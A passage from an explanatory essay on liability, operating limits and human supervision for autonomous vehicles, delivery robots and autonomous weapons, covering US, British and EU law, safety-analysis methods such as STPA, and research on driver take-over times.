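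Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, especially as the jury put most of the responsibility on the driver. The attorneys general of those three states want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only the compensatory damages Tesla owes. Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that Tesla was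 still urging the court to vacate the verdict in November 2026. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car.

Even if the verdict survives, it will not settle who is liable when a car has no driver. Companies that run driverless taxis often develop, deploy and supervise them, so fewer parties share responsibility. But traffic police have had nobody to ticket. California changed this on 1 July 2026. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees an apparent traffic violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer of the autonomous technology, and may tell the car's remote operator that it is coming. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the department then investigates, decides what the manufacturer must fix, and may restrict or revoke its permit if it cannot. The notice does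 not compensate anyone, so a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi still needs a settlement or a lawsuit.

### Britain: deciding in advance who answers for the driving

Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles who answers for a car's driving before the car goes on the road. To pass the self-driving test, a car must be able to travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The transport secretary assesses this for particular locations and circumstances, which the authorisation must specify, so a car could pass for motorways but fail for town centres. A system that needs a watchful driver, as Autopilot did in 2019, could not pass anywhere.

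Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, which would typically be the manufacturer or software developer. The entity has general responsibility for making sure that the car continues to pass the test, and must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. If the car, while driving itself, does something that would be an offence if a person were driving, the transport secretary can order the entity to prevent a repetition, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. Compensation can cover even "inconvenience or annoyance". Regulations will determine the maximum penalty and may link it to the company's turnover.

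The user-in-charge is a person who sits where she could take control while an authorised feature does the driving. If the car runs a red light, she has committed no offence. This immunity has limits:

- It ends if the car asks her to take over and she has not done so by the end of a set period. The car must still deal safely with her failure, and if it does not, she may keep her immunity.
- It does not cover her if she deliberately interferes with the car's equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised locations.
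- She still has a driver's other duties, including being fit and qualified to drive. She also commits an offence if she uses the feature when the car is in an obviously dangerous state.

A user-in-charge who claims the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, so she may need the car's data. She is still much better protected than the safety driver whom Arizona prosecutors charged after a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018.

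For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Using a driverless car without an authorised feature and a licensed operator's oversight would carry up to two years in prison, or up to life if the car killed someone. The operator's licence does not relieve the rest of a fleet business of its duties. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* describes a hypothetical lorry that returns to its depot with a sensor covered in road dirt, leaves again at 5am and fails to detect another vehicle properly. Investigators would probably ask both whether the software malfunctioned and why anyone let the lorry leave with a dirty sensor.

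These rules mostly concern offences and penalties. Compensation comes mainly from an earlier law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. Under Part 1, if an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the damage. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective, and the car need only have partly caused the accident. Herbert Smith Freehills explain that the insurer can claim against anyone else who was liable, and may pay less if the injured person was partly at fault. The difficult argument about software therefore falls to the insurer, a large company with experts, and the victim doesn't have to wait for the result.

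Much of the 2024 scheme was not yet in operation in late 2026. The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed in June that authorised cars should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* noted in October that Parliament had not yet approved the statement, and that consultation on the rest of the framework would probably come around the turn of the year. Until cars can be authorised, none can have an authorised self-driving entity, and nobody can claim a user-in-charge's immunity.

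The part of the 2024 Act covering permits for passenger services came into force in May 2026, and the government has opened a pilot scheme for cars without a human driver. According to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*, the government must list these cars under the 2018 Act so that its insurance rule can apply to them. The government aims to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027.

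### The European Union: making defects easier to prove

The new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Liability for defective products* (2024), addresses the problems of proof. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states had to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. The 1985 rules therefore still apply to most robots now at work. But a substantial modification counts as putting a new product on the market, so a major update could bring an older robot under the new rules.

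Software counts as a product under the Directive, whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server, and a company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, a court must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability it has to keep learning. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A warning alone does not make a defective product safe.

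On compensation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU came close to closing Matthias's responsibility gap. They state in the Directive's preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates.

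Claimants also get help with evidence. If a claimant has a plausible case, the court can require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that non-specialists can understand. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. This includes lacking a data recorder that the law requires.
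- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- The case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Tom, the injured care-home resident, could probably rely on the rule about obvious malfunctions, even though nobody was negligent. But the manufacturer would still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Member states may exclude this defence for some types of product, so whether Tom receives compensation may depend on where he lives.

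The Directive places much less responsibility on deployers. A hospital that buys a robot is not liable under the Directive unless it modifies the robot so much that it counts as a manufacturer. Otherwise, a patient who thinks the hospital chose the wrong corridor has to rely on national law, usually negligence. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier where AI was involved, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

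The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on deployers of systems it classes as high-risk. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs, report serious incidents and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle-approval law.

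The Machinery Regulation is more relevant to a hospital carrier or a warehouse robot. From 20 January 2027, it requires manufacturers to assess a machine's hazards before sale, including hazards from behaviour the machine is designed to develop later. A person supervising an autonomous mobile machine must be able to stop it remotely. Most of these duties fall on the manufacturer. If someone is injured and the manufacturer breached a duty meant to prevent that injury, the claimant can use the breach to establish a presumption that the product was defective under the Product Liability Directive.

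### One accident under three sets of rules

Suppose a car that is driving itself hits Ana as she stands beside her parked car, and breaks her leg. Her losses come to 100,000 in local currency. Ben, who owns the self-driving car, was reading in the driving seat, as the manufacturer had told him he could. Two days earlier, the manufacturer had released an update that made the car worse at recognising stationary vehicles. We assume that in Britain the 2024 Act is fully in force and the car was authorised for that road, and that in the EU the new Directive covers the car.

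| Place | Whom Ana claims from | What she has to prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | The manufacturer, and perhaps Ben. | A defect that caused her injury, or carelessness by Ben. | Each pays the share that the jury assigns. If it puts 90% on the manufacturer, the manufacturer pays 90,000 and Ben or his insurer pays 10,000. |
| Britain | Ben's insurer. | That the car was driving itself and caused at least part of the accident. | The insurer pays 100,000 and can try to recover it from the manufacturer. |
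| European Union | The manufacturer. | A defect that caused her injury, with help from the presumptions. | The manufacturer pays 100,000. |

In the EU, Ana may also have a quicker claim against Ben's motor insurer under national law, which the Directive leaves in place. Without that claim, she might have to argue with a manufacturer about its software while she is still recovering.

The results differ more if the car had only driver assistance and Ben was supposed to be watching the road. If a Florida jury divided fault as in *Benavides*, the manufacturer would pay 33,000, plus any punitive damages, and Ben would pay 67,000. In Britain, Ben's ordinary motor insurance would pay the 100,000 once Ana had proved that he drove carelessly. The insurer might then seek a contribution from the manufacturer. In the EU, if the car was defective, the manufacturer would owe Ana the full 100,000, because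 someone else's fault does not reduce its liability to the victim. It could then try to recover part of this from Ben under national law.

The EU's rule resembles the principle in Miller's Rules that one person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. It also protects Ana if Ben has no money. Florida's division seems fairer to a manufacturer that contributed only a little to the accident, but it makes the victim bear the risk that another wrongdoer cannot pay.

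### Whether liability makes deployers choose carefully

The usual economic case for liability is that people take more care when they have to pay for the harm they cause. This works only if they expect to pay for most of it. Suppose that keeping the delivery robot out of a corridor during visiting hours would cost the hospital £20,000 a year, and would remove a 5% annual chance of an injury costing £1 million. The restriction prevents an expected £50,000 of harm, so it is clearly worthwhile. But suppose an injured patient has only a 50% chance of proving her case, and that the hospital would pay a third of the damages if she did:

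£1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × ⅓ ≈ £8,300

A hospital that cared only about its legal costs would leave the robot in the corridor. Real hospitals also care about their patients and reputations, but these invented figures show how difficulties of proof and shared fault can weaken the incentive to move it. Strict liability for the manufacturer makes claims easier to prove, but it does not put the full cost on the hospital, which chose the corridor. The manufacturer may respond by restricting where buyers can use the robot, if it knows enough about their buildings.

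Punitive damages can make up for cases in which a wrongdoer escapes payment, and in *Benavides* they were nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation. But they are hard to predict. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement (Electrek, 2026), which may have been a reasonable gamble but suggests that it did not expect to owe four times as much. The case has also been slow. More than seven years after the crash, Tesla still does not know what it will have to pay, and in that time it has repeatedly had to decide where drivers may use its systems. Dozens of similar cases are pending, though, so the verdict probably matters more to Tesla's future decisions than to those it made in 2019.

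Insurers can react faster by charging more for a robot in a crowded street than in a fenced yard. To do this well, they need to know where robots operate and what goes wrong. Britain has not yet decided on insurers' access to vehicle data, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A small operator may go out of business before it pays a large claim, which is one reason to require insurance and financial soundness in advance.

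If deployers had to pay for every accident but gained little from a safer machine, some would also keep using people for jobs that robots could do with fewer injuries. Companies might prefer to sell systems that keep a human driver legally responsible, even if drivers are bad at supervising them. Britain's rules make such systems less attractive to sell by reserving words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised or listed vehicles from 7 January 2027. "Autopilot" is not among the eight terms in the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026), so anyone objecting to that name would have to rely on the Act's broader ban on confusing marketing.

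Liability therefore gives deployers a useful but probably insufficient reason to choose contexts carefully. Britain's requirement that somebody specify and assess the locations first is better suited to that decision because it applies before anyone is hurt, but it covers only road vehicles. No comparable official approves the corridors where a hospital sends its robot, so patients depend largely on how well the hospital and the developer assess those corridors.

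## Specifying where and among whom a robot may operate

Somebody has to write down the conditions under which a robot may operate in a place such as a hospital corridor. A manager may think the corridor is suitable because it is wide, quiet and well lit, but a developer can't test a robot against that impression, and a porter can't use it to tell whether the corridor has changed since the hospital approved it. Engineers have good methods for specifying such conditions, but these work best for things that instruments can measure, and much of what goes wrong between robots and people is hard to measure.

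### The operational design domain

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developers designed it to operate. The term comes from J3016, the standard in which the engineering body SAE International also defines the levels of driving automation. For a pavement delivery robot, the domain might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Condition | Limit | How the robot or its operator checks it |
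|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped pavements in one district, at least 1.8 metres wide | Satellite positioning and cameras, compared with the map |
| Slope | No steeper than 1 in 12 | Tilt sensor |
| Surface | No snow, ice or loose gravel | Thermometer, wheel slip, cameras |
| Visibility | At least 30 metres | Cameras and laser scanner |
| Hours | 7am to 9pm, except when the school lets out | Clock and school timetable |
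| Crowding | No more than ten people within 10 metres | Cameras |
| Remote link | Delay under half a second | Test signals |

All seven conditions must hold at once, so good weather does not make up for a narrow pavement. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently, the robot would be inside its domain only 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of the time. The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, because bad conditions, such as snow and poor visibility, often coincide. Even so, an operator that has promised all-day deliveries will be tempted to relax the limits. A deployer can safely narrow the domain, as a hospital does when it bars a carrier robot during visiting hours, but widening it requires new tests.

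The robot's software has to detect when a condition is about to fail, as well as when it has failed. Suppose fog is closing in and the nearest place to wait without blocking anyone is 60 metres away. At 1.5 metres per second the robot needs 40 seconds to get there, so it must set off while visibility is still above the limit. Some conditions fail without warning, such as when a radio link drops. Wherever the robot is, it then has to make a fallback stop, the state its designers chose for when it cannot continue safely.

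Other conditions are difficult or impossible to sense. Black ice looks like wet paving. A map does not show that a crew closed a lane this morning, and such closures have caused problems for robotaxis on freeways. No sensor can reliably detect whether a person in the robot's way is able to step aside. Conditions that require something to be absent are especially risky. If a hospital allows its carrier robot into a corridor only when nobody there is using a walking frame, but the robot's sensor misses thin metal tubes, a corridor full of frames will register as clear.

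Designers have three ways to deal with such conditions. They can ask a person to check, for example by walking the route each morning. They can substitute a stricter condition that the robot can measure, such as staying indoors below 3°C instead of avoiding ice. Or they can build a robot that is safe whether or not the condition holds, which is usually the best solution and the most expensive. All three methods address only the conditions that someone has thought to list.

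### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, addresses harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers cases like the welding arm that hits a cleaner while following its program perfectly. It sorts the situations a vehicle may meet by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The same division works for a delivery robot:

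| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The robot meets a pram on a wide pavement, and tests show that it passes slowly and well clear. | Low sun blinds the camera, and engineers have measured when this happens. |
| **Unknown** | A street band is playing. Nobody has tested this, but the robot would pass without trouble. | A mirrored shop door makes the software misjudge where a pedestrian is, and nobody has noticed. |

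Engineers deal with known hazards by redesigning the robot or narrowing its domain. They look for unknown hazards through simulation, trials on varied routes and reports from the field. When a tester discovers the problem with the mirrored door, the danger stays the same, but the developer now has a duty to address it.

Nobody can count the hazards that remain unknown, which is one reason developers prepare a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is also a strong reason to start with a small domain. For example, a robot kept out of a shopping street won't encounter a mirrored door there, so its operator avoids that hazard without having to discover it.

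The table does not record who knows about each hazard. The hospital robot's developer, for example, knew how poorly the robot's sensor detected walking frames, but the hospital did not. A developer that counts a hazard as known therefore still has to tell the people who can keep the robot away from it.

### A delivery robot at a kerb ramp

In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, described crossing a street in Pittsburgh and finding a delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed. The lights changed while she was still in the road. The robot was stationary and had not touched anyone, so it would have passed a simple collision test.

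System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such dangers before they cause harm. Nancy Leveson developed it, and she and John Thomas explain it in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). They treat accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works. The following analysis applies STPA to a robot about to cross a road as a wheelchair user comes the other way.

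The analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent. These include injury and damage to property, and should also include a person being unable to get off the road or along the pavement. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss in bad enough surroundings. One hazard here is that the robot comes too close to a person for either to avoid contact. Another is that the robot blocks the only step-free way off the road while someone needs it. Analysts who listed only injuries from collisions might never identify the second hazard.

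Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what and what information comes back. The city grants the operator a permit and receives complaints. The operator sets the robot's rules and receives its records. A remote assistant can take over the robot and sees its camera images and alerts. The software commands the wheels and receives sensor data. The wheelchair user has no control over the robot, although she is most affected by what it does.

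**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Problem with the command | Example at the ramp |
|---|---|
| It is missing. | The software does not tell the robot to clear the ramp as she approaches. |
| It causes the hazard. | The software tells the robot to stop on the ramp because a person is close ahead. |
| It comes at the wrong time. | The software tells the robot to back away only after the lights have changed. |
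| It lasts for the wrong time. | The software ends the manoeuvre while the robot's front wheels are still on the ramp. |

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, they work out why each of these could happen. The software may have classified her as a parked object and be waiting for a route round her. Or it may have recognised her and followed a rule to stop whenever a person is within 1.5 metres, which prevents collisions in most places but strands her here. If the robot alerts the remote assistant only after standing still for 20 seconds, and the lights change six seconds after it stops, the assistant will be about 14 seconds too late. The robot may also receive the right command but be unable to obey it because a second robot is waiting behind. And if the robot has no telephone number on it, her complaint may never reach the city, which will then renew the permit.

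The analysts can turn these scenarios into requirements. The robot should wait well back from the ramp, and start across only if the crossing and the far ramp are clear. If someone appears when the robot is already on the ramp, it should get off the ramp, because stopping there is dangerous. The operator should also remove from the domain any crossing that has no room for the robot to wait.

STPA does not produce probabilities. This avoids false precision, because there is seldom good data on how often software will misread an unusual scene, but it does not help a manager with forty scenarios and the budget to fix ten choose among them. The results also depend on who takes part in the analysis; a wheelchair user would probably have mentioned the blocked ramp early on.

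There is little evidence on how often such encounters happen. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* quotes a councillor in Glendale, California, who saw a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person. Tu's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* cites an official in Santa Monica, where one company runs 50 to 100 robots, who said complaints are infrequent. But complaints undercount the problem if people don't know where to send them. Even if the problem is rare, it may repeatedly affect the same few people, because wheelchair users often can't move off a kerb as most pedestrians can.

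### What specifications leave out

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) is about software that people want to make fair, such as programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Engineers make a problem manageable by abstraction, which means ignoring details that seem irrelevant. The paper describes five traps that follow when the ignored details are social, all of which apply to robots.

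The framing trap is to leave out part of the system in which the result occurs. For example, a designer might measure how accurately a care robot hands out pills but never consider what the nurse does with the time saved. In *Embodied AI in Social Spaces*, Landowska, Gomez Bergin and colleagues (2025) report that most robots have failed to become a meaningful part of care settings, and they blame this partly on a narrow focus on technical performance. Their paper introduces a project intended to do better but does not yet show that it works.

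The formalism trap is to assume that a formula can fully capture a social idea. A city may require robots to give way to pedestrians, and an engineer may translate this as keeping one metre away. A robot that follows an old man for 200 metres, staying one metre behind him, satisfies the one-metre rule, but he may reasonably feel that it is hurrying him.

The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be a machine. Camron Bridgford, who worked on a delivery robot pilot in four American cities, told Tu that residents asked why the city was worrying about robots when broken pavements kept their children from walking safely to school.

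The most important trap for deployers is the portability trap, which is moving a system to a new setting as if the setting did not matter. The victims' lawyer in *Benavides* in effect accused Tesla of allowing this with Autopilot. Pavements vary even more than roads. IBTimes Singapore's *Counting the Collisions* notes that in American cities their width, surface and kerb cuts change from block to block and are poorly recorded. A company can correct its map by surveying the new district, but it is harder to survey habits, such as whether local people walk in the road when the pavement is busy.

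Mathematical proof does not remove this problem. Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues (2026), in *FormIDEAble*, consider a rescue robot that finds a fallen person and must either ask a nearby survivor to help or call a professional. Their software looks for the strategy with the lowest expected cost that also satisfies

P(reach *G* and cost ≤ *B*) ≥ *p*

Here *G* might be that the survivor gets help, *B* might be a time limit, and *p* might be the probability that the designers require. The guarantee holds only under the model's assumptions, including an estimate of how likely the survivor is to agree.

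Suppose asking the survivor works only if he agrees, a refusal leaves too little time to call anyone else, and the required probability of success is 85%. If his estimated chance of agreeing is 90%, asking him meets the requirement. But if people in this building are more frightened and only 60% agree, the robot will fail in four cases out of ten, even though the calculation contains no error. Lestingi and colleagues include a way to retrain the predictor when its accuracy falls, but the system can detect the fall only after encounters have gone worse than expected. They evaluated their approach in simulations, which cannot show how accurate the estimates would be in a real evacuation.

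The last trap, the ripple effect trap, is to forget that people change their behaviour when a machine arrives. Pedestrians who learn that a robot always stops may start walking straight at it. But a Chicago resident told MyJoyOnline that people often step into the street to let robots pass. Those people are no longer close to the robot, so its records will show a pavement with plenty of room and few close encounters, which the operator may mistake for evidence that it is safe to add more robots.

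Designers cannot avoid abstraction, since a specification that included everything would be useless, but Selbst and colleagues want them to draw the boundary so that it includes the people and institutions around the machine. In practice, a deployer could treat every move to a new district as a new decision. It could also send someone to watch the pavement a few months after the robots arrive, because the original specification may no longer describe the conditions there.

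### Changing the place to suit the robot

When a robot cannot operate in a place, people can change the place to suit it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this enveloping, after "envelope", the industrial robotics term for the space within which a robot can work. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), he points out that people use a dishwasher, a simple machine inside a box that suits it, rather than a humanoid robot standing at the sink. A lift shaft and the fence around a welding arm are also envelopes.

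Scott Robbins argues in *AI and the Path to Envelopment* (2020) that enveloping a machine protects people better than requiring that they be able to follow its algorithm's reasoning. Obscure reasoning matters less if the machine works in a setting where it cannot hurt anyone. But people can build the envelope only if they know the machine's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. For example, a hospital that knows its carrier robot navigates by ceiling lights can warn the electrician before he replaces them.

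Robbins's approach is convincing for dishwashers and warehouses, but on a pavement the space that suits the robot already belongs to other people. Floridi warns that people may end up adjusting to their technologies because that is the easiest way to make things work. A pedestrian who steps into the road to let a robot pass is adjusting in this way. If 100 robots each make 200 people a day step aside for three seconds, those people lose almost 17 hours a day in total, while the delivery company and its customers get the savings. The delay is trivial for most people, but someone who cannot step aside may be unable to complete their trip.

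Some changes benefit everyone. Bridgford told Tu that missing pavements, poor kerb ramps and bad maintenance were the biggest structural barriers, and repairing them would help wheelchair users as much as robots. The delivery company Coco has begun sending reports of obstructions to a navigation app for blind people. A reasonable test for any change is whether residents would want to keep it if the robots left. The city could fairly share the cost of a new kerb ramp with the operator, because residents would want to keep it. If the city agrees at all to a ban on café tables, the operator should pay for it, since residents would not want the ban to continue without the robots.

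Consent is harder to arrange on the street, since an operator cannot ask every passer-by. Warehouse workers can at least negotiate through an employer or a union, while people on the street depend on public officials. A Glendale councillor complained that "no one asked us for permission", and the city has considered a temporary ban while it works out operating rules, insurance, accessibility standards and limits in busy areas. Chicago approved its trial in 2022 but has since banned robots from two small areas. San Francisco confines them to less busy parts of the city, so a public authority in effect sets part of their operational design domain.

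Individuals have little say once the robots are there. Mediafax's *Pensionară de 78 de ani, încătușată deoarece a blocat un robot* describes how Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, was arrested in Philadelphia after standing in front of a delivery robot because she believed they take couriers' jobs. She was deliberately obstructing it, and the police may well have been right about the law. The case still shows how far the usual burden can shift when a private company's machine is allowed on the pavement. Officials can best obtain something like consent by making a public decision before deployment, giving particular weight to people who cannot easily get out of the way, and setting a date to reconsider.

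### Autonomous weapons: fixing the context by law

A robot's developer, its deployer or a local authority sets most limits on where and among whom it may operate. Many states want international law to set these limits for autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines these as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention after a person has activated them. This definition includes landmines as a crude example.

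Sparrow objected that nobody could satisfactorily be held responsible for the deaths autonomous weapons cause. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concentrates instead on what a commander can know. The law of war requires her to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. When she activates an autonomous weapon, she does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. She therefore has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active.

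This quickly becomes unmanageable. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes covers a sixth of a square-kilometre-hour. One that searches 100 square kilometres for a day covers 2,400, or 14,400 times as much, and an ambulance could turn up in any of it. The Red Cross therefore wants a treaty to impose several limits:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, radars and missiles. A house that enemy soldiers are using may be a lawful target, but only for as long as they use it, and a weapon's sensors may not detect that they have left.
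- **Duration and area:** limits on how long the weapon operates and how far it can range.
- **Scale:** a limit on the number of times it can apply force.
- **Situation:** use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

A person should also be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, as far as this is feasible. Where it isn't, the weapon should destroy or disable itself. The Red Cross would ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand and predict, and those that target people.

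Many systems already operate under similar limits. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and with a person watching. The ICRC worries that these constraints are loosening, and it cites mines as a precedent. In 1996 states agreed to rules on fencing and monitoring minefields and on how long mines could stay active. Most states soon decided that these rules did not protect civilians enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. The precedent suggests that limits on where and among whom a weapon operates can fail when nobody remains to maintain them.

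A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) includes many of the same ideas in weaker form. It would prohibit using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. But it says only that states "should" restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and keep the weapon within a defined perimeter. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning. This wording was provisional, because the group treats no part of the text as agreed until the whole text is.

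*Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes three main US objections to the draft: existing law already demands human judgement where it matters, fixed standards would handicap armed forces against enemies who ignore them, and commanders remain accountable anyway. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The United States holds that no single threshold suits every weapon. For instance, a defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input than a munition circling over a city.

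That example supports the Red Cross as much as the United States, because the two weapons differ largely in where they operate. A treaty could permit more autonomy in one environment than in another. The objection is stronger against the proposed ban on use near civilians, which could prevent a city from using an autonomous system to defend itself against a drone attack too fast for people to handle. Limits on duration and area would also be hard to verify, since they may be software settings that other states cannot inspect. The Red Cross's best reply to the claim that existing law suffices is that states disagree about what that law requires, so a commander cannot just look it up.

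Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Convention's members decide by consensus, and Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using that rule to block treaty negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that by September 2026 had accepted the text from the Convention's group of governmental experts as a basis for negotiation. In October, 163 states in a United Nations committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

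The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations before the Convention's review conference in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries support legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final document. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years.

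The experts may recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, but any one of the Convention's 128 parties can block that, and some observers want states to start a process outside the Convention. For now, each state decides how long its autonomous weapons may search, over what area and for which targets, subject to its own reading of existing law.

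## Human supervision and the transfer of control

Human supervision is the most common safeguard for civilian robots, and the Red Cross wants it for autonomous weapons too. Drivers watch self-steering cars, porters watch hospital delivery robots, and remote assistants answer requests for help from driverless taxis. Supervision appeals to deployers because it needs little new engineering and reassures the public. But it works only if the supervisor notices a problem, understands it and can act before anyone gets hurt. Murphy and Woods's third law requires control to pass smoothly between machine and person, and decades of research explain why it often doesn't.

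### Why monitoring a reliable machine is hard

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants. Designers automated these plants partly because they thought human operators were unreliable, but they left the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including dealing with failures. The operator's contribution may therefore become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

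An operator supervising a machine has to check that it is working and take over if it isn't. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm is better, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine fail more often either, since operators would stop trusting it.

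Even an alert operator may be unable to judge what the machine is doing. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A hospital carrier with a sticking wheel might correct its steering for weeks, and the porter would see it travel straight until it could no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

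Taking over is hard too, because a person who has not been controlling a process knows little about its current state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. A supervisor responding to an alarm may have only a few seconds, and their skills may have faded through disuse. Bainbridge concludes that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She thinks engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

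*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to her paper, argues that specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability when it is an asset, and that few of their usual solutions would work without it. This is a useful correction, because a porter who notices a wet floor is doing something nobody specified. But the porter is more likely to notice it while working in the corridor than while watching a screen on which nothing has happened all morning. Together, the two papers suggest giving supervisors an active part in the work where possible, instead of asking them only to wait for a failure.

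### How long drivers take to resume control

The best measurements of these transfers come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a person sat in a driving simulator while the car drove itself, until an alarm sounded or a hazard appeared. The researchers measured how long the person took to brake, steer or press a button. The studies produced 520 average times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

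At 65 mph, a typical freeway speed, a car travels about 29 metres per second. During an average take-over it therefore covers

29 m/s × 2.72 s ≈ 79 metres

before the driver has done anything. Braking firmly to a halt takes roughly another 60 metres, assuming a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared.

Some conditions make a large difference:

| Comparison | Change in average time | Change in distance at 65 mph |
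|---|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer | 39 metres more |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer | 35 metres more |
| An audible alarm instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 seconds shorter | 41 metres less |
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter | 29 metres less |

The results for closed eyes and audible alarms come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the others.

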